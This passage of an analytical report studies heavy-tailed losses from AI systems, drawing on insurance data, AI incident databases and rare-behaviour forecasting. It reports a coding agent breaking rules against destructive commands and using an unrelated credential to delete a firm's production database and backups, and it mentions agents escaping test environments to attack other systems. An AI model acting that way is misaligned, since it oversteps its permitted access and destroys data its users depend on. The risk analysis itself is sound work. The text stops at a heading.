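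Henderson and colleagues conclude that the risk is more insurable than people tend to think. They compare a $200 billion cyber loss with natural disasters. In the past 20 years, five disasters each cost more than $100 billion after adjusting for inflation, and two of them cost more than $200 billion. The insurance market survived those disasters, and cyber losses on that scale should be much rarer.

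However, their 206-year return period is for all losses of $200 billion or more. With α = 0.74, half of those losses exceed $510 billion, and 18% exceed $2 trillion. Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which an attack on the financial system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer finds such extrapolations hard to believe, but the best-fitting power law implies a loss of that size about once in 1,000 years. Anyone who uses the curve to show that $200 billion is manageable must also accept what it implies about larger losses.

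Insurers pay only part of the damage from a cyber event. Parametrix estimated that 10% to 20% of the CrowdStrike loss was insured. If the same share of a $200 billion loss were insured, insurers would owe $20 billion to $40 billion, and their customers would bear the rest.

The other defence is that the pure power law is too pessimistic. Henderson and colleagues note that as news of NotPetya spread, companies it had not reached shut down their computers to avoid infection. Johansmeyer argues that cyber damage is easier to reverse than hurricane damage, which can require repairs at tens of thousands of separate places. Both arguments support a curve with a cutoff, which the claims data cannot rule out. They apply less well to an event that spreads faster than people can react, as the CrowdStrike update did, or one that permanently destroys data. Johansmeyer's support is also not independent,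 since Henderson and colleagues thank him for substantially refining their study's main story.

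## What AI incident records show about the size of harms

Henderson and colleagues could study cyber catastrophes because insurers already had thousands of claims. Insurers have few claims for losses caused by AI systems, so researchers mostly use databases of news reports to study how large those losses get. The main public databases don't give the dollar cost of each incident or a nearly complete list of incidents above some threshold, and researchers would need both to fit a tail as McNeil did for Danish fires.

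### The databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly from the media, about harm involving AI. By October 2025 it had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the same incidents. A language model reads the reports and rates each incident from 0 to 5 in ten areas, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. Each area has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so each incident gets 30 ratings. The tracker's export of 10 June 2026 had 1,498 incidents.

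MIT reports that the language model's output matches expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. It also warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that any patterns are only indicative.

Most of these incidents also differ from the failures that a firm deploying an agent would worry about. The largest group, with 567 incidents, involves malicious actors, mainly fraudsters. Failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves account for 314, or 21%. Even if every incident had a dollar figure, a tail fitted to all of them would largely reflect losses from criminal use of AI.

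### Why severity ratings can't give a tail index

Estimating α requires knowing how many times larger one loss is than another. The ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unspecified amount.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give some of the counts for direct financial harm. Of the 1,498 incidents, 1,166 have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5, so at most 332 have a rating of 2 or more. Suppose that all 332 do. Incidents at level 5 are then 33 times rarer than incidents at level 2 or above. If losses follow a power law, and the smallest loss at level 5 is R times the smallest loss at level 2, then

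α = log(33) / log(R)

| Assumed R | Implied α |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 |

The same ratings can therefore imply a finite or an infinite mean, depending on dollar amounts the analyst has to make up. If the tracker published a dollar range for each level, researchers could fit a distribution to the counts. They would still need actual amounts for level 5, which has no upper limit. Losses of $50 million and $50 billion could both get a 5, and if the tail is heavy, the average depends mostly on how large the level 5 losses are.

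### What the concentration analysis measures

Giudici and colleagues used versions of the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, to measure how concentrated the ratings are. A Gini index of dollar losses would help show how heavy the tail is. For a Pareto distribution with tail index α, it equals 1/(2α − 1), which is 0.2 at α = 3 and 0.71 at α = 1.2.

Giudici and colleagues had no dollar amounts, so they applied the index to the number of incidents at each severity level, combining direct, indirect and inferred harm. Environmental harm was the most concentrated, at 0.461, followed by infrastructure at 0.459 and property at 0.450. Malicious content was the least concentrated, at 0.359.

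We calculate from the paper's formula that the index for each of the three kinds of harm would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. The index for environmental harm is almost exactly 0.462 because nearly all incidents have the same low rating for it. The paper also scores how far the ratings lean towards the severe end. For direct harm, ranking the ten areas by this score reverses their concentration ranking, except for one swap between adjacent areas.

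Giudici and colleagues warn that a high concentration value doesn't mean severe harm. But they also suggest that the most concentrated areas may deserve a closer look when people set priorities. That suggestion is hard to justify if those areas rank highly because so few incidents there did serious damage.

### Autonomous vehicles

Abraham and colleagues examined the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025. They rated 33 negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, so 96% were negligible or minor.

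These ratings don't show that the harm was small, because they measure impact on national security. Abraham and colleagues point out that fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018 did not count as severe. One of the three incidents rated substantial was a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

The incidents were added up using weights of 1 for a negligible incident, 3 for a minor one and 10 for a substantial one. The three substantial incidents then make up 17% of the total. With a weight of 1,000 each, they would make up 95%. A study of the tail should test whether a few events dominate the total, but here the choice of weights determines the result.

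Vehicle incidents also allow a rare test of the database's completeness, because companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report every collision within ten days. The database records between zero and four vehicle incidents a month, while the state records up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts are only weakly correlated (0.12). After the operator Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The database's count, which is based on news reports, rose slightly over the same period, though not significantly, as the press covered the suspension.

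Missing minor collisions would not in itself bias a tail estimate. But the records depend on news coverage, and nobody has shown that they include all the costly incidents.

### News reports per incident

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) fits a power law with an exponent of 2.53 to the number of news reports per AI incident. The study used language models to find reports of AI incidents in hundreds of millions of news articles, then grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. About 30% of the incidents have a single report, the average is 4.9 and the most-reported has 151.

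If 2.53 is the exponent of the survival function, it equals α. If it is the exponent of the density, as in the papers by Newman and by Clauset and colleagues, α is 1.53. The mean is finite in both cases, but the variance is finite only in the first.

The exponent describes the number of reports per incident, which measures attention rather than harm. In Abraham and colleagues' data, autonomous-vehicle incidents average 7.5 reports each and deepfake incidents 3.8, a difference that reflects journalists' interest and is very weak evidence about cost. To get an exponent for dollar losses, we would have to divide α by γ, the power at which losses grow with the number of reports, as with stolen records and cyber victims. Suppose a loss 100 times larger gets only ten times as many reports, so that γ is 2. The two readings of the exponent then give loss exponents of about 1.27 and 0.77, and only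 the first implies a finite mean loss. The analysis has no dollar amounts from which to estimate γ.

Even as a measure of attention, the exponent depends on how the software groups the reports. In an early trial, Zhang and colleagues grouped reports that were linked by a chain of matches, and more than 260,000 of them ended up in one incident. They then required every report in a group to match every other. This stricter rule tends to split real incidents, and in a test it produced 476 groups from 351 known incidents. The software also looks for matches only among the 150 most similar articles in each of two searches. Since the largest incident has 151 reports, that limit may have cut off the tail.

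### The incident-to-usage index

Trout and colleagues, whose July 2026 insurance plan was mentioned in the first section, tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: frontier AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures from OpenAI, and disclosures from Anthropic, such as the number of accounts it banned. Their usage index combines user numbers, messages, the volume of text processed and companies' spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year. From these growth rates, they estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by 80% over the period.

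The fall in incidents per unit of use does not depend on any single series. With all series included, the 2025 rate was 20% of the 2023 rate, and removing one series at a time gives between 11% and 31%. But the series measure very different things. A banned account may be a harm that the company prevented, and a lawsuit is an allegation. In the only comparison within one company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, a fall of only about 12% per message. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection may be hiding a larger improvement.

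None of these series includes the cost of an incident, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not address the distribution of losses. If usage grows faster than the incident rate per use falls, the total number of incidents still rises, and so does the chance of at least one very large loss.

### Are the tails thickening?

Their argument that the worst losses are growing is separate from the index and relies on individual cases. They move from the airline chatbot's refund policy in 2022 and the solar company's lawsuit in 2025 to a growing number of wrongful-death suits, each of which they think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also cite experiments in which AI capabilities improved faster than reliability. Their most vivid example is Anthropic's Mythos models, which found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers when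 safeguards were off or circumvented.

These cases are anecdotes, and the amounts in them aren't comparable. One is a refund an airline had to honour, another is a sum a plaintiff claims, and the settlements are a guess about the future. Deaths look like a recent escalation only if the series starts with a chatbot case in 2022, because the AI Incident Database includes the earlier fatal Tesla and Uber crashes. Trout and colleagues reasonably leave out cars because their subject is frontier AI, but that leaves them with only a few years of history.

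Even a real rise in the largest loss would not necessarily mean a heavier tail, because α stays the same if companies let agents handle more money and every loss grows in proportion. To show that the tail is getting heavier, researchers would need dollar amounts for both large and ordinary losses, and would have to find that the large ones are growing faster.

The argument from capabilities is stronger than the argument from lawsuits. More capable systems can do more damage, so the maximum possible loss has probably risen. But we can't infer from this how often losses come near that maximum.

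Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also produced the index. The company stands to gain if firms and insurers believe that agent losses are dangerous but manageable with good underwriting, which is roughly what the report concludes. The co-authors include academics and people from insurers, brokers and AI laboratories, and the report states that they do not necessarily endorse all of its claims. The company's commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the appendix openly describes the index's weaknesses. But someone with loss data and less to gain from the result needs to test the claim about tails.

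### Break-ins with no reported damage

A loss dataset can record an alarming event as a loss of zero. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from controlled test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction. Yet *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (Reuters, 27 August 2026) described these as incidents that "did not cause reported damage".

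A list of dollar losses would probably leave these events out, and even if it included them, a fit to losses above a threshold would exclude them. Leaving them out is correct as accounting, but it discards the evidence that such break-ins can happen. If we treat the three companies' disclosures as independent events with the same chance of causing damage, the fact that none of them did is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance as high as 63%.

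The losses recorded as zero are also provisional. Investigating a break-in takes staff time even if nothing is lost, and some costs appear only when somebody makes a claim or sues. An early estimate can be far too low, as Cyence's was for NotPetya.

Losses can also be missing from the data. Reuters gives the example of a company that lets an AI agent into its network to fix security flaws. If the agent exploits a flaw and exposes sensitive data, there is no conventional hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the outset. The loss may therefore not fit the usual definition of a cyber incident, and researchers who looked only at cyber claims could miss it.

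### Borrowing a distribution from a similar risk

With so little data on AI losses, analysts can borrow a distribution from risks that seem similar, as Perrier (2025) proposes. The result depends heavily on which risk they pick. The table uses four estimates of α from earlier sections and a pure Pareto distribution of losses. Amounts are multiples of the smallest loss.

| Source of the borrowed tail | α | Mean loss | Loss that one in 1,000 exceeds |
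|---|---|---|---|
| Danish fires | 2.0 | 2 | 32 |
| French cybercrime complaints | 1.24 | 5.2 | 260 |
| Negligent cyber incidents, SAS OpRisk | 1.15 | 7.7 | 410 |
| Negligent cyber incidents, Advisen | 0.64 | infinite | 49,000 |

Negligent cyber incidents are probably the closest match to an AI agent's mistakes, but the two databases of such incidents lead to different conclusions about whether the mean loss is finite, and their estimates of the one-in-1,000 loss differ by a factor of about 120.

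Applying a tail estimated from losses in one setting to another assumes that whatever limits the largest losses in the first also limits them in the second. This is doubtful for AI agents. A clerk who misreads an instruction makes one wrong payment at a time, and a colleague may notice. An agent can repeat the mistake thousands of times before anyone looks. However, a firm can restrict an agent's permissions more tightly than an employee's, which might make the tail lighter.

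The borrowed α also does not determine the scale of AI losses, so the analyst still needs some data on ordinary losses. A bad choice of α would take a long time to correct, because even with 25 large AI losses, the Hill estimator's standard error is about 20% of α, which is too large to distinguish 0.9 from 1.1.

### Pricing scenarios

*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a different substitute, in which underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each written scenario of an AI catastrophe. The expected yearly loss is then the sum of each scenario's probability times its cost.

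Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the underwriters settle on three scenarios:

- a $10 million loss once in 10 years, which contributes $1 million a year
- a $1 billion loss once in 200 years, which contributes $5 million
- a $100 billion loss once in 5,000 years, which contributes $20 million

The total is $26 million a year. It would be $6 million if the list left out the worst scenario, and $106 million if that scenario happened once in 1,000 years instead of once in 5,000. The method therefore depends on the list including the scenarios that matter most, and on people being able to distinguish between very small probabilities. The scenarios also can't overlap, or the total will count some losses twice.

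A finite list of scenarios with finite costs always gives a finite expected loss. This doesn't show that the tail is light, because whoever wrote the list chose the maximum. The three scenarios above imply an α of about 0.7 between $10 million and $100 billion, and a power law with that α would have an infinite mean if it had no upper limit.

Analysts can use this calculation to compare priced scenarios with a distribution taken from similar risks. If the scenarios imply an α of 3 and every similar risk has an α near 1, the underwriters have probably set the probabilities of the worst cases too low or left some of those cases out. Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence, because the underwriters may have based their probabilities on the same cyber losses.

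Scenarios are easier to price when they are based on a real incident. For example, an underwriter could estimate what a coding agent's deletion of data at the company PocketOS would have cost a larger firm or one without backups. But a few years of deployment are too few to tell whether to expect an unprecedented catastrophe once in 1,000 years or once in 5,000.

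## How large the loss is when a coding agent deletes company data

PocketOS is a small American company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database (the live database customers rely on) in nine seconds. The agent was doing routine work, and nobody had attacked the company. The same mistake could have cost almost nothing or ruined the firm, depending on what the agent could access and which copies of the data survived.

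### What happened at PocketOS

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives the most detailed account. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test version of the system, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It did this with an API token (a credential that lets one program give commands to another) that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data.

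One command removed the volume along with the backups that Railway stored in it. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars from businesses that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

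Railway had restored PocketOS's data by 27 April, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, confirms that the customer got everything back. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Some accounts leave out the recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss". Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) also says that the backups were lost.

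Someone who recorded the incident on Saturday would therefore have entered a much larger loss than someone who waited until Monday. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab gives a dollar figure for the loss.

### Four factors in the size of a loss

We can write the cost of the destroyed data as a product:

loss = V · D · (1 − R) · N

- V is the value exposed, meaning everything the agent could reach.
- D is the share of it that the agent destroys.
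- R is the share of the destroyed data that someone recovers.
- N is the number of copies of the agent that make the same error.

At PocketOS, V was most of what the business ran on, D was close to 1 and N was 1. R looked low over the weekend, when three months of records seemed to be gone, but it ended close to 1. The formula leaves out the losses from the interruption, which recovering the data doesn't undo. The rental businesses had already spent their Saturday doing emergency work by hand.

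R can differ between two identical errors. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions on the website's dashboard. Nothing in the agent's command at PocketOS made its data easier to recover.

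A count of what an agent deleted is a poor measure of V. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, but those files could be a company's accounts or temporary files that a program can regenerate. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* mentions two other deletions, one that included 2.5 years of records and one with a reported size of $57,000.

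### How an ordinary error gets a power-law tail

Suppose that the value exposed varies between firms with a power-law tail, and that the share destroyed has nothing to do with the size of the firm. The error itself can then be completely ordinary, and the losses will still have a power-law tail with the same α. This follows from Breiman's lemma, which *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) states for a product of two independent non-negative quantities. If V has tail index α, and D has a finite moment of some order above α, then for large x

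P(V · D > x) ≈ E[D^α] · P(V > x)

A share can't exceed 1, so all its moments are finite and the condition always holds.

We can see why from the pure Pareto distribution in the running example. If the agent destroys a fixed share d, the loss exceeds x only when the exposure exceeds x/d. This has probability (10,000·d/x)^α, which is d^α times the probability that the exposure exceeds x. Averaging d^α over all possible shares gives E[D^α].

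Take α = 1.1 and let the share be uniform, so that the agent is as likely to destroy 5% of the data as 50% or 95%. Then

E[D^1.1] = ∫₀¹ d^1.1 dd = 1/2.1 ≈ 0.48

If the minimum exposure is $10,000, about 1 firm in 160 has more than $1 million exposed, and about 1 error in 330 destroys more than $1 million. For $10 million, the proportions are about 1 firm in 2,000 and 1 error in 4,200. Both probabilities fall by a factor of 12.6 for each tenfold increase in size because, by the lemma, the two tails have the same slope and differ only in height.

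Making the agent more careful also makes large losses rarer but leaves α at 1.1. If 99% of errors destroy nothing and 1% destroy everything, E[D^α] is 0.01, and large losses are about 48 times rarer than when the share destroyed is uniformly distributed.

If we know only an upper bound on the tail of the exposure V, a version of the lemma in *Tail indices for AX+B recursion with triangular matrices* (2018) still gives an upper bound on the tail of the product, with the same constant E[D^α]. *Foundations of regular variation on topological spaces* (2025) extends the lemma to multipliers with several components. If lost data, downtime and legal claims all scale with the same exposure, they can all have the same tail index as that exposure.

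### Is firm size a good measure of exposure?

Nobody has published the distribution of V for AI agents, so the usual substitute is firm size. Axtell (2001), in *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes*, used data on all tax-paying firms in the United States and found that the probability a firm is larger than s is inversely proportional to s, so α = 1. A related paper by Axtell, *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf-Distributed*, gives a total of about 5.5 million firms, of which more than 16,000, or about 1 in 340, had over 500 employees. An exact inverse law starting at one employee would predict 1 in 500, so the match is rough but reasonable over such a wide range.

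The estimate of α depends on how firm size is measured. *Firm Entry and Exit with Unbounded Productivity* (2019) quotes Axtell's figures as 1.06 for employment and 0.99 for receipts. The mean is finite only if α is above 1, and the data can't settle such a small difference. The paper also argues that α must be above 1 in its model of competition, because otherwise no stable equilibrium would exist, but this result is only about the model.

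Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2023) raise a more serious objection in *Heavy tailed but not Zipf*. Using confidential Census Bureau data, they find that a lognormal fits the sizes of American firms better than a Pareto distribution does. A combination of the two fits better still, but the α of its Pareto part is not near 1. *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size* (2024) also reports that a lognormal fits well, sometimes better than a power law. If exposure is lognormal, its mean is finite and the argument from Breiman's lemma no longer produces a power law. The losses would still be heavy-tailed, because multiplying a wide lognormal by a uniform share preserves most of its spread.

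Firm size is also only a proxy for exposure. Exposure may grow faster than firm size, as the worst breaches did in Maillart and Sornette's data, which would give it a heavier tail. However, an agent at a large firm seldom has access to the whole firm. The token at PocketOS had account-wide access, the broadest that Railway offers, so the exposure was close to the size of the business. If the token had been restricted to one project, V would have been the value of that project, which may depend very little on the company's size.

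These estimates also describe a firm picked at random, but incidents are more likely at firms that run many agents. If the number of agents is proportional to firm size and each agent can reach everything, the exposure of the firm where a random incident happens has a tail index 1 lower than the exposure of a randomly picked firm. This is an extreme case, but it shows that knowing how many firms use agents is not enough to derive a loss distribution.

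### When the factors rise together

Breiman's lemma assumes that exposure and the share destroyed are independent, and dependence can greatly change the expected loss. Suppose two factors each equal 1 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, so each has a mean of 10.9. If they are independent, their product has a mean of 10.9 × 10.9, or about 119. If they always move together, the product is 1 with probability 0.9 and 10,000 with probability 0.1, so its mean is about 1,001. In that case, an analyst who estimated both averages correctly and multiplied them would get less than an eighth of the true expected loss.

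Dependence can also change the tail index. The share destroyed is at most 1, so it can't make the loss's tail heavier than the exposure's, however the two are related. The number of copies has no such limit. Suppose α is 1.1 for exposure and firms with more to lose run more copies, with N growing as V^0.2. The loss then grows as V^1.2, so its tail index is 1.1/1.2, or about 0.92, and its mean is infinite. If instead larger firms have better safeguards and the share destroyed shrinks as V^(−0.2), the tail index rises to 1.1/0.8, or about 1.4. *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector* (2024) extends the lemma to some kinds of dependence, but it isn't yet known which kind applies to agents.

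Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, build a model around this problem. They work in the Federal Reserve system, though the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They adapt the way banks calculate expected credit losses:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share of it that nobody recovers. The blast radius is how much the agent's action can reach. An attack can increase the harm, the unrecovered share and the blast radius at once by provoking harmful actions, suppressing detection and gaining wider access.

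A simulation covered 500,000 sessions of an agent in customer operations, each with 12 steps at which the agent could do damage. An attack occurred in 3% of sessions. During an attack, the chance of a harmful financial action rose from 0.4% to 18% per step, the recoverable share fell from 85% to 25%, and the blast radius grew by a factor of 2.5. Multiplying the averages of the three factors gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the average loss in the simulation was $1,775. The 99.9% VaR was $373,084. Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% involved an attack.

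Nagaraj and Lee chose these parameters to illustrate the mechanism, so the dollar amounts are not forecasts. The PocketOS deletion involved no attacker either, but its factors also had a common cause. One token gave the agent access to the whole account and to an API route with no undo period, and the deletion also erased the backups. An engineer who had estimated each weakness separately might have thought it unlikely that all of them would matter in the same incident.

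Their results for many agents are relevant to N. Covering losses at the 99% level takes the equivalent of $2,245 in capital for a single agent. With 256 independent agents, it takes only $153 per agent, because losses from bad sessions average out. If the 256 agents share a base model, it takes $782 per agent, because an attack that works on one tends to work on the others.

### Threshold crossings

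Heavy tails may also come from sudden changes in the AI system itself. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a system with a control parameter *a*, which might represent computing resources or the intensity of an attack. The system stays in a safe state with zero loss until *a* exceeds a critical value *c*. It then jumps to a new state, and the loss depends on how far it moves. Perrier concludes that the losses have a tail close to a Pareto distribution.

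The conclusion depends on what happens just above the threshold, and the paper uses two incompatible assumptions. In the theorem, the loss becomes infinite as a approaches c from above. The displacement could then be (a − c)^(−m), and if the loss is the power p of the displacement, it exceeds y only when a lands within y^(−1/(mp)) of the threshold. As long as a has some chance of landing there, the probability of this is roughly proportional to y^(−1/(mp)), so

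α = 1/(mp)

With m = 1/2 and p = 2, α is 1 and the mean is infinite. The heavy tail arises in the same way as when you divide 1 by a random number between 0 and 1, and it can arise even if the control parameter doesn't have a heavy tail.

The paper's derivation uses the other assumption, that the displacement is (a − c)^m. The loss is then smallest just past the threshold c and grows as a increases, so any heavy tail has to come from the distribution of the control parameter a. With the same m and p, the loss is proportional to a − c, so a normally distributed parameter gives a light-tailed loss. Perrier acknowledges that different distributions of the parameter can give different tails, and gets the Pareto form by assuming a distribution that produces it.

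The model could describe some AI failures, but Perrier has no data and does not specify what the control parameter would be. The model adds little to the explanation of the PocketOS loss. The change from a harmless task to a deletion was abrupt, but the size of the loss depended on what the volume contained and who had another copy.

### Permissions, backups and other limits

Any of these mechanisms can fail to produce a heavy tail if something caps the loss. In the running example with α = 0.8, a firm cap of $1 million per loss lowers the mean from infinity to about $86,000. With α = 1.1, the same cap lowers it from $110,000 to about $47,000.

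Firms can set such a limit in several ways. Narrow permissions limit V, a separate backup limits the unrecovered share, and a spending cap limits what a payment agent can lose, if the cap applies to the total and not only to each payment. Railway's documentation describes daily, weekly and monthly backup schedules. If a daily backup survives, the firm loses at most about a day of new records, compared with about 90 days if the newest copy is three months old.

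PocketOS had several safeguards in place or available:

| Safeguard | What it should limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against destructive commands | chance of an error | the agent broke them |
| Restricted tokens | value exposed | the token had access to the whole account |
| 48-hour undo period | unrecovered share | it covered the dashboard but not the API |
| Backups of the volume | unrecovered share | the deletion made them unavailable |
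| Railway's disaster backups at another site | unrecovered share | Railway recovered the data |

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the second row. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab says tokens with narrower permissions existed but admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway has since extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions through the API.

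If the mean loss is finite without a limit, a limit that usually works lowers it almost as much as a perfect one. Suppose a $1 million limit fails 1% of the time, independently of the size of the exposure. At α = 1.1, these failures add only about $630 to the mean loss. At α = 0.8, they make the mean infinite again, even though losses above $1 million are 100 times rarer than with no limit. Independence is an optimistic assumption when the safeguard is stored in the same place as the data.

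Human approval is another imperfect limit. *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, by the database tool company Prisma, says that Prisma's software refuses the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person explicitly consents. Prisma considers even this insufficient and wants systems in which an agent can't start a catastrophic action at all. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, human reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, but they can't examine everything when many actions need attention at once. About 660 irreversible transfers would still get through in a million sessions.

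Nagaraj and Lee prove that only prevention can make irreversible harm acceptable, however much a firm spends on review or recovery. Their proof assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action, which comes close to assuming the result. The assumption is fair for an agent that completes a deletion in nine seconds with nobody watching, but not for one that has to wait for approval. It can also be hard to know in advance which actions are irreversible. Less than two weeks before Railway reversed a deletion made through its API, its staff had described such deletions as permanent.

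### Data that would separate these mechanisms

To find out which mechanism dominates, researchers would need records of the separate factors as well as the final cost. For each incident, the records would cover the value of the data the agent could reach, the share it destroyed, the share recovered and when, the cost of the interruption, the number of copies involved, and which safeguards worked. Logs of agents' actions, which insurers might also use to set prices, could supply some of this. The records should include errors that a safeguard stopped, because without them nobody can estimate how often safeguards fail.

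The first test is to plot loss against exposure on logarithmic axes. If firm size explains the heavy tail, losses should rise roughly in proportion to exposure, giving a slope near 1. A steeper slope would mean that other factors also rise with exposure. If permissions and backups are effective, the line should flatten above some level of exposure, with many losses close to a limit and few beyond it. Under a threshold model, losses should change sharply at a particular value of a measured control parameter, even when exposure is similar on both sides of that value.

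Separating the factors could also reduce the amount of data needed. Even 100 losses measured in dollars would be too few for the Hill estimator to distinguish an α of 1.1 from 1. The share destroyed is much easier to study because it lies between 0 and 1. If shares are uniformly distributed, 100 incidents are enough to estimate the constant 0.48 with a standard error of about 0.03. Researchers could then estimate the tail of exposure from data on firms and their permissions, which exist even for firms where no agent has made a mistake. This works only if the share destroyed is unrelated to exposure, or if the incidents cover enough large firms to measure the relationship. Data from small companies like PocketOS alone would provide almost no evidence about that relationship.

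## Forecasting a language model's worst responses from a small test

Incident records cover only failures that have already happened. A developer can also test a model before release to estimate how often it will misbehave, but a test covers thousands of inputs and a deployment may cover billions. If one request in ten million makes the model do something dangerous, a test of 10,000 requests will almost certainly miss it, but the model will do it about 100 times in a deployment of a billion requests.

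### Why random testing needs so many trials

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, described this problem for AI agents that learn by trial and error. In their example, a self-driving car company decides that one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least that far to find out whether the car crashes rarely enough to be worth deploying.

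If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That chance is 37% after 1/p trials and 5% after 3/p trials. (The paper puts it above 50% after 2/p trials, but its formula gives 14%.) One agent in the study controlled a simulated humanoid body and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, which is more than the agent's training took.

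Estimating the average loss is harder still. For losses between 0 and a, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the true average exceeds the test average by ε or more with probability at most δ, as long as

n ≥ a² · ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

If the worst loss rises from 1 to 100 million, the number of trials required by Hoeffding's inequality rises by a factor of 10^16. Uesato and colleagues call such losses heavy-tailed, though a loss with a fixed maximum is light-tailed under the definition used here. The factor of 10^16 is also larger than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality accounts for the size of the worst loss but not its rarity. If a crash happens about once in 100 million trips, the variance of the loss is about 10^8, and a bound that uses the variance raises the required number of trips by a factor of roughly 10^8, which is still more than any company could afford.

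They trained a predictor on failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often, then concentrated the tests on the starting conditions that the predictor rated most dangerous. This found failures with 198 times fewer episodes in a driving simulation and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The method works only if the final agent fails in ways similar to its earlier versions.

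### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at the AI company Anthropic, instead extrapolated from near misses. A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same query, so each query has an elicitation probability p, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. Queries with p = 10^(−4) and p = 10^(−12) would both pass almost any ordinary test, but the first is much closer to failure.

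The forecast has five steps.

1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the deployment queries, and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share of queries above each one from its rank. The i-th highest gets a share of i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of those shares: ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
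5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. This gives the score that one query in n exceeds, ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability of exp(−e^(−ψₙ)).

The score runs from minus infinity at p = 0 to plus infinity at p = 1, so the line cannot predict a probability above 1. Suppose the line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries gives p = 10^(−8) for one query in 100 and 10^(−4) for one in 1,000. The exponent has halved, and because the line is straight, it halves again with every further tenfold increase in n.

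| Queries | Forecast p of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 |

In this example, sampling one response to each test query would probably have shown no failures, but the forecast for a million queries includes a query whose responses fail about a third of the time.

A straight line in step 4 means that the scores have an exponential tail, the ξ = 0 case of the generalized Pareto distribution. McNeil estimated ξ from the fire losses, but Jones and colleagues fix it at zero. They justify this by analogy with training, where a model's error tends to fall as a power of the amount of computation. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln p might fall as a power of the number of queries. The analogy is suggestive but doesn't rule out a curved tail, and they list testing the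 fit of each extreme-value distribution as future work.

### How accurate the forecasts were

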